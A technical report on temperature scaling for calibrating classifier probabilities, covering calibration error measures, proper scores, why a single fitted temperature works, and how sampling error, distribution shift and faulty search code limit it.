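# The limits of temperature scaling: fitted temperatures, shifted data and the reach of a single scalar

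## What temperature scaling does and how its success is measured

Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities that a trained classifier attaches to its predictions. A classifier sorts inputs such as photographs, medical records or sentences into a fixed set of classes, and most modern ones output a probability for every class. Those probabilities are often systematically wrong. For example, a neural network may assign 95% probability to each of a thousand answers but get only 850 of them right. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, which an engineer fits on labelled data held back from training. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such corrections, describes it as probably the most widely used method of its kind.

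Users of language models know temperature as a number they choose by hand to make generated text more or less random. Temperature scaling uses the same arithmetic but fits the number to data, and this report concerns fitted temperatures.

### From logits to probabilities

A classifier with K classes first computes K raw scores, z₁ to z_K, which can be any real numbers. These are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Temperature scaling adds one division before that step:

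p_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

Suppose a network for animal photographs produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox.

| Temperature | Cat (logit 2) | Dog (logit 1) | Fox (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| T = 1 (no change) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| T = 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Cat comes first in every row because dividing the logits by a positive number cannot reorder them. Temperature scaling therefore preserves accuracy, since it changes the confidence of a prediction but not the predicted class. For every input, it raises the original ratio between any two class probabilities to the power 1/T. Cat is 2.72 times as probable as dog at T = 1, 1.65 times (the square root) at T = 2, and 7.39 times (the square) at T = 0.5. As T grows without limit, the three probabilities approach one third each, and as T approaches zero, the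 probability of cat approaches 1.

Temperature scaling also works on models that expose only their probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one has exactly the same effect as dividing the logits by T.

### What it means for probabilities to be right

Which row of the table is right depends on how often photographs with those logits show cats. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and it has stronger and weaker versions when there are more than two classes. Full calibration requires the whole vector to match, so among all inputs that receive the probabilities 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%, the three classes must occur in those proportions. Top-class calibration requires only the largest probability to match, so 50.6% of the predictions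 made with 50.6% confidence must be correct. If such photographs were cats 50.6% of the time, dogs 45% and foxes 4.4%, the bottom row would satisfy top-class calibration but not full calibration.

The difference between calibrating only the top class and calibrating every class can matter a good deal. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) give the example of a diagnostic system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. The doctor needs the 10% to be right as well as the 50%. Much of the literature nevertheless tests only the top class, and in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) complain that later authors do not always notice how much weaker that requirement is.

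### Fitting the temperature

Temperature scaling starts from a trained model and leaves its weights unchanged. The engineer runs the model on a validation set of labelled examples not used in training and records the logits. A numerical search then finds the temperature T that gives the lowest average log loss on those examples. At test time, the engineer divides each new logit vector by this T before applying the softmax.

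Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label. It is 0.105 if the true label was given 90%, and 2.303 if it was given 10%. As a simplified example, suppose the validation set holds 100 photographs, of which 50 show cats, 32 dogs and 18 foxes, and every photograph has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The average log loss is 1.503 at T = 0.5, 1.088 at T = 1, 1.020 at T = 2 and 1.029 at T = 3, and the search would stop at a temperature very close to 2.

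Mattei and Loureiro interpret the fitted temperature by comparing the actual log loss with the loss one would expect if the network's probabilities were true. At T = 1 the expected loss averages 0.832, well under the actual 1.088, and the gap measures the network's overconfidence. At T = 2 both losses are 1.020. The fitted temperature is the one at which the two are equal on average over the validation set, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they are equal for each kind of input separately.

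The search for T is easy because the loss is a convex function of 1/T and so has no false minima. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) recommends bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the minimum. The search fails if the model classifies every validation example correctly, which can happen by luck when the validation set is small. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the search drives the model towards total certainty. To prevent this, Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a slight penalty to the objective.

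### Expected calibration error

Checking the result is harder than producing it. A network's confidence is a continuous quantity, so almost no two predictions share exactly the same value, and one cannot count how many of the predictions made at 83.172% were right. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into bins by confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE), in the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made standard, is

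ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n the total. They used 15 bins of equal width, and most later work copied them.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins, even when the model and the data stay the same. For example, a model might make 100 predictions with 62% confidence, of which 72 are right, and another 100 with 78% confidence, of which 68 are right. With a single bin from 60% to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so ECE is zero. If that bin is split at 70%, each half has a gap of ten percentage points between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.10.

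Errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin, and Kumar and colleagues prove that binning can therefore only lower the calibration error when data are unlimited. They also construct cases in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is visible on real models too. They recalibrated an image network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins; finer bins put it at least twice as high. (These figures use a root-mean-square version of the measure, but the authors found the same pattern for ECE.)

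Limited data biases ECE in the other direction. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 80% confidence, usually the number of correct ones won't be exactly eight. The average gap is almost ten points, and because ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences had the same distribution as those of a real image network. On samples of 200 predictions, 15-bin ECE was regularly large. Using bins with equal numbers of predictions reduced the bias. The bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem because people use ECE to decide whether a correction has worked.

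This also affects the choice between methods. Roelofs and colleagues used a careful estimate of the true error to find the best of three corrections (temperature scaling and two more flexible ones) for each of ten image networks. Standard ECE ranked the same correction first for three of the networks, while their own variant, which adapts the number of bins to the data, did so for seven. Many published comparisons of temperature scaling with its rivals use standard ECE, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point in those comparisons deserve little weight.

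Binning is even harder for full calibration, because the bins must divide the space of whole probability vectors. *V-ECE* (2026) identifies the histogram approach's poor scaling with the number of classes as a basic weakness, and Silva Filho and colleagues observe that most such bins would be empty.

ECE has another flaw that more data would not fix. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that assigns a probability of 50% to every image in a collection that is half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it does not distinguish dogs from cats.

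### Proper scores and their two parts

Log loss and the Brier score do not have this defect. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Neither needs bins, but neither measures calibration alone, since both also depend on how well the model tells the classes apart.

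The two contributions can be separated exactly. Take all the inputs to which a classifier gives the same probabilities p₁ to p_K, and let q₁ to q_K be the frequencies with which the classes occur among them. The average log loss over this group is

−Σ q_k log p_k = Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k) + (−Σ q_k log q_k)

The first term on the right is the calibration error. It is zero when the stated probabilities equal the frequencies and positive otherwise. The second is the refinement error, which depends only on how mixed the group is, not on the stated probabilities. For the Brier score, the corresponding terms are Σ (p_k − q_k)² and Σ q_k(1 − q_k). Meteorologists knew the split for the Brier score by the 1960s, and Bröcker extended it to proper scores in general in 2009.

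For the 100 photographs above, the log loss of 1.088 at T = 1 consists of 0.068 of calibration error and 1.020 of refinement error. Setting T = 2 removes nearly all of the calibration error. The refinement error remains because the model gave the photographs of cats, dogs and foxes the same logits, so its output doesn't distinguish them. Similarly, the Brier score falls from 0.656 to 0.615, all of which is refinement error to three decimal places.

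Temperature scaling is a calibration map, a function applied to a trained model's outputs to correct its probabilities. Those outputs are the map's only input, so if the network gives identical outputs for a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, no map can separate them. A map can also raise the refinement error by sending two different outputs to the same value, which merges two groups. In the extreme case, a map ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies, which gives nearly perfect calibration but discards everything the network learned.

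A drop in a proper score after recalibration must therefore come from lower calibration error. Berta and colleagues state this as a theorem in their 2025 paper: a classifier's calibration error equals its loss minus the lowest loss that any calibration map could reach. The *CalArena* benchmark accordingly ranks methods by how much they reduce a proper score, which counts any refinement error they add against them, and uses ECE only as a diagnostic. Its main measure is the Brier score, because log loss becomes infinite if a method assigns zero probability to even one true label.

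Temperature scaling never merges two different outputs, so any drop in log loss it produces comes entirely from removing calibration error. But the drop does not show how much calibration error is left. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with ten test cases in three classes. The classifier assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to four cases, of which three belong to the first class and one to the second. It assigns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to the other six, of which one belongs to the first class, three to the second and two to the third. The log loss is 1.12, of which 0.29 is calibration error and 0.83 is refinement error. An unrestricted map could remove all of the 0.29, but the best single temperature, about 5.9, reduces the loss only to 0.93. It cannot fully correct the group of six because the classifier ranks the rarest class first there, and changing the temperature does not change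 the ranking.

### Where the method came from

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 proposed a test for forecasts of binary events. Austin and Steyerberg (2019) describe the procedure as regressing the observed outcomes on the log odds of the forecast probabilities and examining the slope. A slope of 1 indicates agreement, a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they vary too little. The slope is equivalent to 1/T, though Cox used it to diagnose forecasts rather than correct them. Medical statisticians still use the test.

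Support vector machines output a signed distance from a decision boundary, not a probability. To convert these distances into probabilities, Platt (1999) first trained the machine and then fitted an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a slope and an offset.

Guo and colleagues dropped the offset, used one slope for all classes, and applied the result to the deep networks of 2017, which they had found badly overconfident. They wrote that they knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibration. Their paper made the method popular, chiefly because the single number matched or outperformed more complex maps on most of their datasets. Scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning, now includes temperature scaling.

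Guo and colleagues also assumed that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. The fitted temperature is the best one for the validation set. The best temperature for the test set is a different number, unknown in practice, and the two may be far apart when the validation set is small or the test data come from somewhere else. One question about the method is therefore whether the fitted temperature is right for the test data. Another is whether a single temperature is enough, and the ten cases above show that this question would remain even if the best test temperature were known.

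## The view that one temperature is usually enough

Defenders of temperature scaling argue that most of the error in a typical network's probabilities is a general excess or lack of confidence, which one number can correct, and that a map with more freedom may do harm when there are only a few thousand labelled examples to fit it on. In their 2025 paper, Berta and colleagues list the method's advantages as speed, use with any number of classes, unchanged accuracy and resistance to overfitting. They also use it to select networks. After each pass through the training data, they fit a temperature, take the remaining loss as an estimate of the network's refinement error, and keep the version with the lowest estimate. This in effect treats the calibration error left after fitting as small enough to ignore. The networks they selected this way had lower test loss than networks selected in the usual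 way.

### The experiments of 2017

Guo and colleagues established this view by testing six calibration maps on nineteen network-dataset pairs. Fifteen pairs used images (birds, cars, house numbers, ImageNet, and small photographs in 10 classes for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100). The other four used news articles and film reviews. Most of the image networks were ResNets and DenseNets, deep convolutional networks that were then the state of the art.

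Three of the rival maps are step functions that replace a range of confidences with one value estimated from the validation set. The other two generalise temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so it has 2K parameters for K classes. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a full K × K matrix and adds an offset for each class, so every new logit can depend on all the old ones. The table gives ECE in per cent for six of the pairings.

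| Dataset (classes) | Network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200) | ResNet 50 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | ResNet 110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | ResNet 110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | ResNet 152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge |
| 20 News (20) | Averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 |
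| Reuters (8) | Averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 |

Temperature scaling lowered ECE in eighteen of the nineteen pairings, and in eight of them by a factor of five or more. The exception was Reuters, where there was little to correct. The method had the lowest ECE in ten of the fifteen image tasks, so Guo and colleagues slightly overstated their results when they wrote that it outperformed all others on those tasks. On the car photographs, for instance, histogram binning (the simplest of the step functions) had an ECE of 1.74%, compared with 2.35% for temperature scaling.

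Their log loss figures are more informative, because log loss is a proper score. No step function beat temperature scaling on log loss in any of the nineteen pairings. Histogram binning had the best ECE on cars, but it raised the log loss there from 0.549 to 0.798, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.531. Step functions give the same confidence to predictions that the network had scored differently, and they can also change which class comes first. On ImageNet, histogram binning raised the error rate of ResNet 152 from 22.3% to 48.1%.

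Compared with vector scaling, however, temperature scaling did clearly better on ECE but about equally well on log loss. It had the lower ECE in fifteen of the eighteen pairings, though most of the gaps were a few tenths of a point or less. Vector scaling had the lower log loss in ten of the eighteen, and only one of those gaps exceeded 0.01. Guo and colleagues attribute the similar results to vector scaling's fitted multipliers, which were nearly the same for every class and so had almost the same effect as a single temperature. They concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was "intrinsically low dimensional".

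Guo and colleagues also suggested why one temperature might be enough. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, further training can lower the training loss only by making the network more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss got worse, and the best temperature rose as training went on. If late training multiplies all the logits by roughly the same factor, dividing them by one number corrects most of the overconfidence. The experiments fit this explanation but don't establish it, and Guo and colleagues didn't claim to have found the cause.

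### Why one number is hard to overfit

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so its best fit on the validation set can never be worse. Its failure on test data comes from its number of parameters, which is K² + K for K classes. On CIFAR-10, with 10 classes, it has 110 parameters and did reasonably well. With 100 classes it has 10,100, which Guo and colleagues fitted on 5,000 validation images, and it overfitted those images. On CIFAR-100 it raised the test log loss of ResNet 110 from 1.50 to 2.56, where temperature scaling lowered it to 1.04, and it raised the error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%. In the *CalArena* benchmark, matrix scaling without well-chosen penalties on its parameters still barely improves on temperature scaling, although Berta and colleagues now rank a well-regularised version, and vector scaling, above temperature scaling.

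By a standard approximation in statistics, fitting p parameters to n examples adds an estimation error of about p/(2n) to the expected log loss on new data from the same source. With 5,000 images, this is 0.0001 for a single temperature. On CIFAR-100, it is 0.02 for vector scaling and about 1 for matrix scaling, though the matrix scaling figure is only indicative because the approximation assumes many more examples than parameters. The figure for vector scaling is larger than almost all the gaps between vector and temperature scaling in the 2017 results. If the two methods perform equally well when fitted on 5,000 images, vector scaling may therefore still have a real advantage that estimation error cancelled out.

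Estimating a temperature adds little error even when the validation set is very small. In the earlier example of 100 photographs of cats, dogs and foxes, where the best temperature was 2, the correction removes 0.068 of calibration error, while estimation error would add about 0.005 on average. The fitted temperature would still be rather uncertain, with a one-standard-error range of about 1.6 to 2.7. With 5,000 such photographs, the range shrinks to between 1.93 and 2.08.

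There is also very little that can go wrong in the search for T. Mattei and Loureiro write the method in terms of β = 1/T and show that the slope of the validation loss, as β changes, is

average over examples of (expected logit − logit of the true class)

where the expected logit is the mean of an example's logits, weighted by the scaled probabilities. The slope is zero exactly where the actual and the expected log loss agree, as they did for the 100 photographs at T = 2.

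The slope of the loss never decreases as β grows, because its rate of change is the average variance of the logits, which cannot be negative. The loss is therefore convex. As β grows without limit, the expected logit of each example approaches its largest logit. If the true class always has the largest logit, the slope never reaches zero, so the validation set must contain at least one error for a fitted temperature to exist. A single error makes the slope's limit positive. The slope then crosses zero exactly once, provided that the network does better than uniform guessing at small β, and the fitted temperature is unique. Guo and colleagues found it in about ten iterations and a fraction of a second, whereas vector scaling on CIFAR-100 took at least a hundred times as long.

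Guo and colleagues derived another interpretation of the zero-slope condition in 2017. Temperature scaling gives the validation examples the probabilities with the greatest total entropy among all assignments whose expected logit equals the true-class logit on average. Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, measures how uncertain a distribution is. It is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. In this sense, the method takes one fact from the validation set and assumes as little as possible beyond it.

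### Newer image models

All of this evidence came from networks that were mostly overconfident, and image networks soon changed. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer and colleagues compared many later models. Some of these, such as Vision Transformers, don't use convolutions, the small sliding filters that earlier image networks relied on. For ImageNet, the researchers fitted each temperature on 10,000 images and tested it on 40,000 others. The newest models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated both before and after temperature scaling. The 2017 trend, in which more accurate networks were worse calibrated, had not continued.

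Minderer and colleagues also used temperature scaling to remove differences in overall confidence that would otherwise obscure the comparison between models. In one experiment, networks trained with label smoothing had the lowest ECE on artificially corrupted ImageNet images. Label smoothing moves some of the target probability away from the true class and spreads it over all classes. After temperature scaling with temperatures fitted on clean images, the network trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. Label smoothing had mainly lowered the networks' overall confidence, which a temperature can do more precisely.

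The direction of the error has since reversed for some models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the more recent networks ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly but had an ECE of 9.4%, against 3.8% for an older and less accurate Vision Transformer. A fitted temperature brought the two down to 1.6% and 2.1%. The method thus works in both directions, and the larger error was the easier one to correct. (An engineer who forbade temperatures below 1, as a guard against validation sets without errors, would have blocked the correction for ConvNeXt.)

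In the same experiments, two more flexible maps, an accuracy-preserving form of isotonic regression and a smooth curve built from splines, gave lower ECE than temperature scaling on all six networks. One of the older networks, the Swin Transformer, gained little from a temperature. On ImageNet, a single temperature was still usually enough for someone who wants to remove most of the error with very little effort, but no longer quite enough for someone who wants the best available probabilities.

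### What a temperature does to a prediction

Experiments of this kind cannot explain why dividing the logits is a sensible correction. Mattei and Loureiro address that question with three theorems about classifiers, the first two of which were already known in other fields.

A prediction at a lower temperature always majorises the same prediction at a higher one, which is a strict way of saying that it is more concentrated. One prediction majorises another if, when each one's probabilities are added up from largest to smallest, its running total is at least as high at every step. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the totals after the first and second probabilities are 86.7% and 98.4% at T = 0.5, 66.5% and 91.0% at T = 1, and 50.6% and 81.4% at T = 2. The same pattern holds for any logits, by a theorem that goes back to Marshall and Olkin in 1965. Entropy therefore rises with T, as do most other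 measures of uncertainty, and a higher temperature never makes a prediction more certain by one reasonable measure and less certain by another.

The guarantee covers each prediction separately, but not averages over many inputs or whole texts that a language model generates one word at a time. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives cat a probability of 99% for one photograph and 25% for each of two others. The average is 49.7%, almost an even split. At T = 2 the three probabilities become 90.9%, 36.6% and 36.6%, and the average moves further from an even split, to 54.7%. Anyone who adds up a classifier's probabilities to estimate how common each class is should therefore check that estimate again after scaling.

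The second theorem concerns the size of the change. Suppose we want a prediction p to have a particular entropy, higher or lower than it has now. Many distributions have that entropy. If p has a single most likely class and gives no class zero probability, the one closest to p is always p at some temperature. The distance from p to a candidate q is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k).

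The divergence equals −H(q) − Σ q_k log p_k, where H is the entropy. The entropy constraint fixes H(q), so minimising the divergence means maximising Σ q_k log p_k under that constraint. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivatives to zero gives log q_k = (log p_k)/λ + constant. So q_k is proportional to p_k raised to the power 1/λ, which is temperature scaling with T = λ.

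Mattei and Loureiro illustrate this with the prediction 1%, 9% and 90%, whose entropy is 0.36, and a required entropy of 0.9. The closest distribution with that entropy has β ≈ 0.37, or T ≈ 2.7, and its probabilities are about 12%, 26% and 62%. An obvious alternative is to blend the prediction with equal thirds until it has the same entropy, which gives about 16%, 20% and 64%. The divergence from the original prediction is then 0.38, compared with 0.34 for temperature scaling. Blending also raises the least likely class more and preserves less of the network's distinction between the classes it gave 1% and 9%.

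This is a good argument for using a temperature to change confidence, but it depends on the chosen measure of distance and takes the required entropy as given. A single fitted temperature sets the entropy of every prediction, and the theorem does not ensure that the resulting entropy is right for both a blurred photograph and a sharp one.

### The only linear map that keeps every predicted class

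The third theorem is new, and it bears most directly on the choice between temperature scaling and its rivals. Consider all maps that are linear in the logits, in the sense that they replace the logit vector z with Wz + b before the softmax, where W is a K × K matrix and b is a vector of K offsets. Matrix scaling is the whole of this family, and vector scaling is the part of it in which W is diagonal. Mattei and Loureiro ask which of these maps are accuracy-preserving, so that the largest entry of Wz + b is in the same position as the largest entry of z for every possible z. They prove that W and b must then have the form

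W = βI + 1αᵀ and b = γ1

where β is a positive number, I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of K ones, α is any vector of K numbers and γ is any number.

The form seems to leave K + 2 free parameters, but the softmax removes all but one. Every row of the matrix 1αᵀ is the same, so multiplying it by z adds the same number, αᵀz, to every logit. The offset γ does likewise. The new logits are

Wz + b = βz + (αᵀz + γ)1

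Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by e^c, and this factor cancels when the exponentials are divided by their sum. So softmax(Wz + b) = softmax(βz), which is temperature scaling with T = 1/β. For example, with β = 0.5, α = (1, 0, −1) and γ = 3, the logits 2, 1 and 0 are halved and then each increased by α·z + γ = 5, giving 6, 5.5 and 5. Their softmax is 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%, the same as at T = 2.

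The proof applies the map to inputs with ties. If all logits are zero, all classes tie for first place. They must still tie afterwards, so the entries of b must be equal. Ties between two and between three classes then force the off-diagonal entries in each column of W to be equal. A tie between all K classes forces each diagonal entry to exceed the rest of its column by the same amount, β. Finally, an input with a single leading class shows that β is positive. The result also covers Dirichlet calibration, a relative of matrix scaling that is linear in the log probabilities.

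Mattei and Loureiro describe the theorem as an argument both for temperature scaling and for nonlinear maps. A linear map that must leave every predicted class unchanged has no more freedom than temperature scaling, which helps to explain why such a simple method competes with larger ones. A more flexible map that preserves accuracy therefore has to be nonlinear. It could, for instance, use a small neural network to choose a different temperature for each input, or average the predictions made at several temperatures.

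The theorem's practical importance depends on how much one cares about strict preservation. Its condition applies to every possible logit vector, and a map that fails it may still change very few predictions on real data. In the 2017 experiments, vector scaling changed the error rate by between −0.20 and +0.61 percentage points, lowering it in several pairings. Someone who can accept changes of that size has no reason to rule out vector scaling on principle. Matrix scaling on 100 classes, however, made eleven more mistakes per hundred predictions. Mattei and Loureiro limit their practical advice to very accurate classifiers, for which they prefer temperature scaling to matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration.

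None of the three theorems implies that the scaled probabilities will be close to the true frequencies. Mattei and Loureiro call the question of why temperature scaling works so well "wide open". They find its success surprising because the best possible map is generally nonlinear, even in very simple cases. The closest thing to an answer is still the 2017 suggestion that training inflates all of a network's logits together.

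## The view that the fitted temperature is the weak point

Even if a single temperature is enough, engineers may not find the right one. In *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024) say that temperature scaling works only as well as the fitted temperature approximates the best temperature for the test data. They say the approximation can be poor because the validation set does not represent the test data or because the algorithm fails to find a good value.

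Their setup adds two more causes. They fit the temperature by minimising a loss such as log loss, but they define the best temperature as the one with the lowest calibration error on the test set, and the two can differ. The validation set is also finite, so chance affects the fitted temperature even if nothing else goes wrong.

| Source of error | What goes wrong | Does more validation data help? |
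|---|---|---|
| Finite data | The validation set is a random sample, and its best temperature differs from that of its source | Yes |
| Objective | The engineer minimises log loss but judges the result by another measure | No |
| Optimiser | The search stops away from the minimum | No |
| Distribution shift | The test data come from a different distribution | No |

The fitted temperature differs from the best test temperature by the sum of these four errors. Each can be positive or negative, so they sometimes cancel. Their typical sizes are very different, and the error that statistical methods handle best is one of the smaller ones.

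### How precisely a validation set determines the temperature

The formula for the slope of the validation loss, which the last section used without proof, takes one line to derive. Take an example with logits z₁ to z_K and true class y, and write β for 1/T. Its log loss is

log[exp(βz₁) + … + exp(βz_K)] − βz_y

The derivative with respect to β is

Σ p_k z_k − z_y

where p_k are the scaled probabilities. The sum is the expected logit, so the fitted temperature makes the average logit of the true label equal to its average under the model. For the earlier 100 photographs, the average true logit is 1.32, and the expected logit is 1.58 at T = 1 and 1.32 at T = 2.

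Differentiating once more gives

Σ p_k z_k² − (Σ p_k z_k)²

which is the variance of the logit under the scaled probabilities. Its average over the validation set, v, is the curvature of the loss. A high curvature means a narrow valley, in which chance variation in the labels moves the minimum only slightly. If the scaled probabilities are roughly right, chance changes the slope by about √(v/n) with n examples. The minimum then moves by that amount divided by v, so

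standard error of β ≈ 1/√(nv)

For the 100 photographs, v is 0.59, which gives the earlier range of 1.6 to 2.7. If no temperature makes the probabilities right, the formula needs a different numerator, but the error is still inversely proportional to the square root of n. The formula does not include the number of classes, so having 1,000 classes does not by itself mean that a network needs more validation data to fit the temperature.

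Real fits behave much as the formula predicts. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) studied Laya, a language model that chooses from a list of options and gives each one a probability. They grouped 1,065 test questions by type and number of options, then fitted a factor to correct each group's existing temperature. To measure the sampling error, they refitted the factors on repeated random draws of the questions, with replacement. For the 681 questions with three to five options, the best factor was 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.82. For the 25 yes/no questions, the interval ran from 0.20, the lowest value they searched, to 0.88.

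An imprecise temperature can still remove most of the error that a better-fitted one would. With only 10 labelled questions per group, the correction lowered the groups' average ECE from 0.143 to 0.089 on held-out questions. With up to 320 per group, the average fell to 0.078. The size of the validation set matters more when the target ECE is very low. For an image network on CIFAR-10, *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports an ECE after temperature scaling of 0.0106 with 5,000 validation images and 0.0244 with 250. Even so, the smaller validation set affected temperature scaling the least of the three maps compared.

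Simulations in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) show the same decline when the best β is known exactly. Both the error in β and the excess log loss fell as the validation set grew from 128 to 8,192 examples, with 500 trials at each size.

### Sampling error and shift in a model with one logit gap

We can compare sampling error with shift using a simple model. Suppose a two-class classifier always gives the class it predicts a logit 4 higher than the other. Its unscaled confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%, on every input. If it classifies 90% of the validation examples correctly, the search finds the temperature at which its confidence is 90%. The odds of being right are then 9 to 1, so 4/T = ln 9 and T = 1.82.

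The variance of the logits at that temperature is 4² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.44. With 1,000 validation examples, moving one standard error either side of the fitted β gives temperatures from about 1.74 to 1.91. With 100 examples, the range is 1.58 to 2.15. Variation within these ranges has a modest effect on the stated confidence. The fitted confidence equals the validation accuracy, so it has the same standard error, which is about one percentage point with 1,000 examples and three with 100.

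The temperature is harder to estimate when errors are rare. With 1,000 validation examples, the standard error of β is about 5% of its value at 90% accuracy, but 14% at 99.9% accuracy, where the set contains only about one error. The stated confidence is still very precise at 99.9% accuracy, because large changes in temperature barely move a probability already close to 1.

Now suppose the test data come from a different source. The model still produces a gap of 4 on every input, but its accuracy is no longer the 90% it had on the validation set.

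| Test accuracy | Best test temperature | Gap between confidence and accuracy, unscaled | The same gap at T = 1.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.72 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.87 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

On the harder test data, the fitted temperature correctly lowers confidence, but by far too little. On the easier data, it increases the gap between confidence and accuracy roughly elevenfold, because confidence was already slightly too low. With these numbers, scaling reduces the gap when test accuracy is below about 94% and increases it otherwise. An overconfident model given harder inputs than expected is therefore usually better calibrated with its fitted temperature than without it.

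The comparison is similar for log loss. Estimating the temperature from 1,000 examples adds about 0.0005 to the expected log loss, and estimating it from 100 adds about 0.005. The shift to 70% accuracy adds 0.154, about thirty times as much as estimating from 100 examples, and the shift to 99% adds 0.071. Collecting more validation data from before the shift would not reduce either of these last two increases. In this example, even a shift of one percentage point in accuracy adds about as much log loss as estimating the temperature from 1,000 examples.

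The example is deliberately severe, because the logits contain no sign that the inputs have changed. If a network's logit gaps shrank on harder inputs, its confidence would fall along with its accuracy and the best temperature would change less. How far real networks do this has to be measured on shifted data.

Laya shows that shift can exceed sampling error in practice too. For questions with three to five options, the released model stores a temperature of 1.76. Khan and Misri's new fit implies 1.33, and their 95% interval implies a range of roughly 1.13 to 1.44, so sampling error in the new fit does not explain the difference. They argue that the stored value may well have been right for the data on which Laya's developers fitted it. (Another language model wrote and labelled the new questions, so accuracy here means agreement with that model, and the size of the shift may not carry over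 to questions that people ask.)

None of this is specific to temperature scaling. Giovannotti and Gammerman instead recommend Venn–Abers prediction, which fits two rising step functions to the validation data and outputs a lower and an upper probability. It has a calibration guarantee and no temperature to estimate. But the guarantee requires validation and test examples to come from the same distribution, so it would not hold under the kind of shift shown in the table either.

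### When the search fails

The loss has one variable and a single minimum, so the search should rarely fail. But Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, found a convergence fault in Guo and colleagues' published code. They ran the code on 1,365 tabular tasks, combining seven kinds of model, 65 datasets and three ways of splitting each dataset. The table shows the average change in test loss compared with leaving the probabilities unchanged.

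| Implementation of temperature scaling | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Code published by Guo and colleagues | +0.0278 | +0.0112 |
| torchcal | −0.0116 | −0.0024 |
| probmetrics (Berta and colleagues) | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |

Someone using the faulty code would have concluded that temperature scaling makes tabular classifiers worse, although a sound search for the same single number made them better. The difference in log loss between the faulty and sound searches was 0.043, almost three times the gain from temperature scaling with the sound search. Guo and colleagues fixed the fault after Berta and colleagues reported it, but comparisons that relied on the old code may understate how well temperature scaling can work.

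Implementation also mattered in an earlier test by Berta and colleagues on models built from many decision trees, where only good implementations of temperature scaling improved the Brier score. Their own code searches for the logarithm of β between −16 and 16 and halves the interval thirty times, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.00000003.

Two easy checks will reveal a search that stopped early, though neither protects against shift. At the true minimum, the validation loss cannot be higher than at T = 1, since T = 1 is one of the temperatures available to the search. The average logit of the true label must also equal the average expected logit.

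If the model makes no errors on the validation set, the loss has no minimum at any positive temperature, as explained earlier. Even a perfect search will then keep lowering the temperature, pushing the model's confidence toward 100%.

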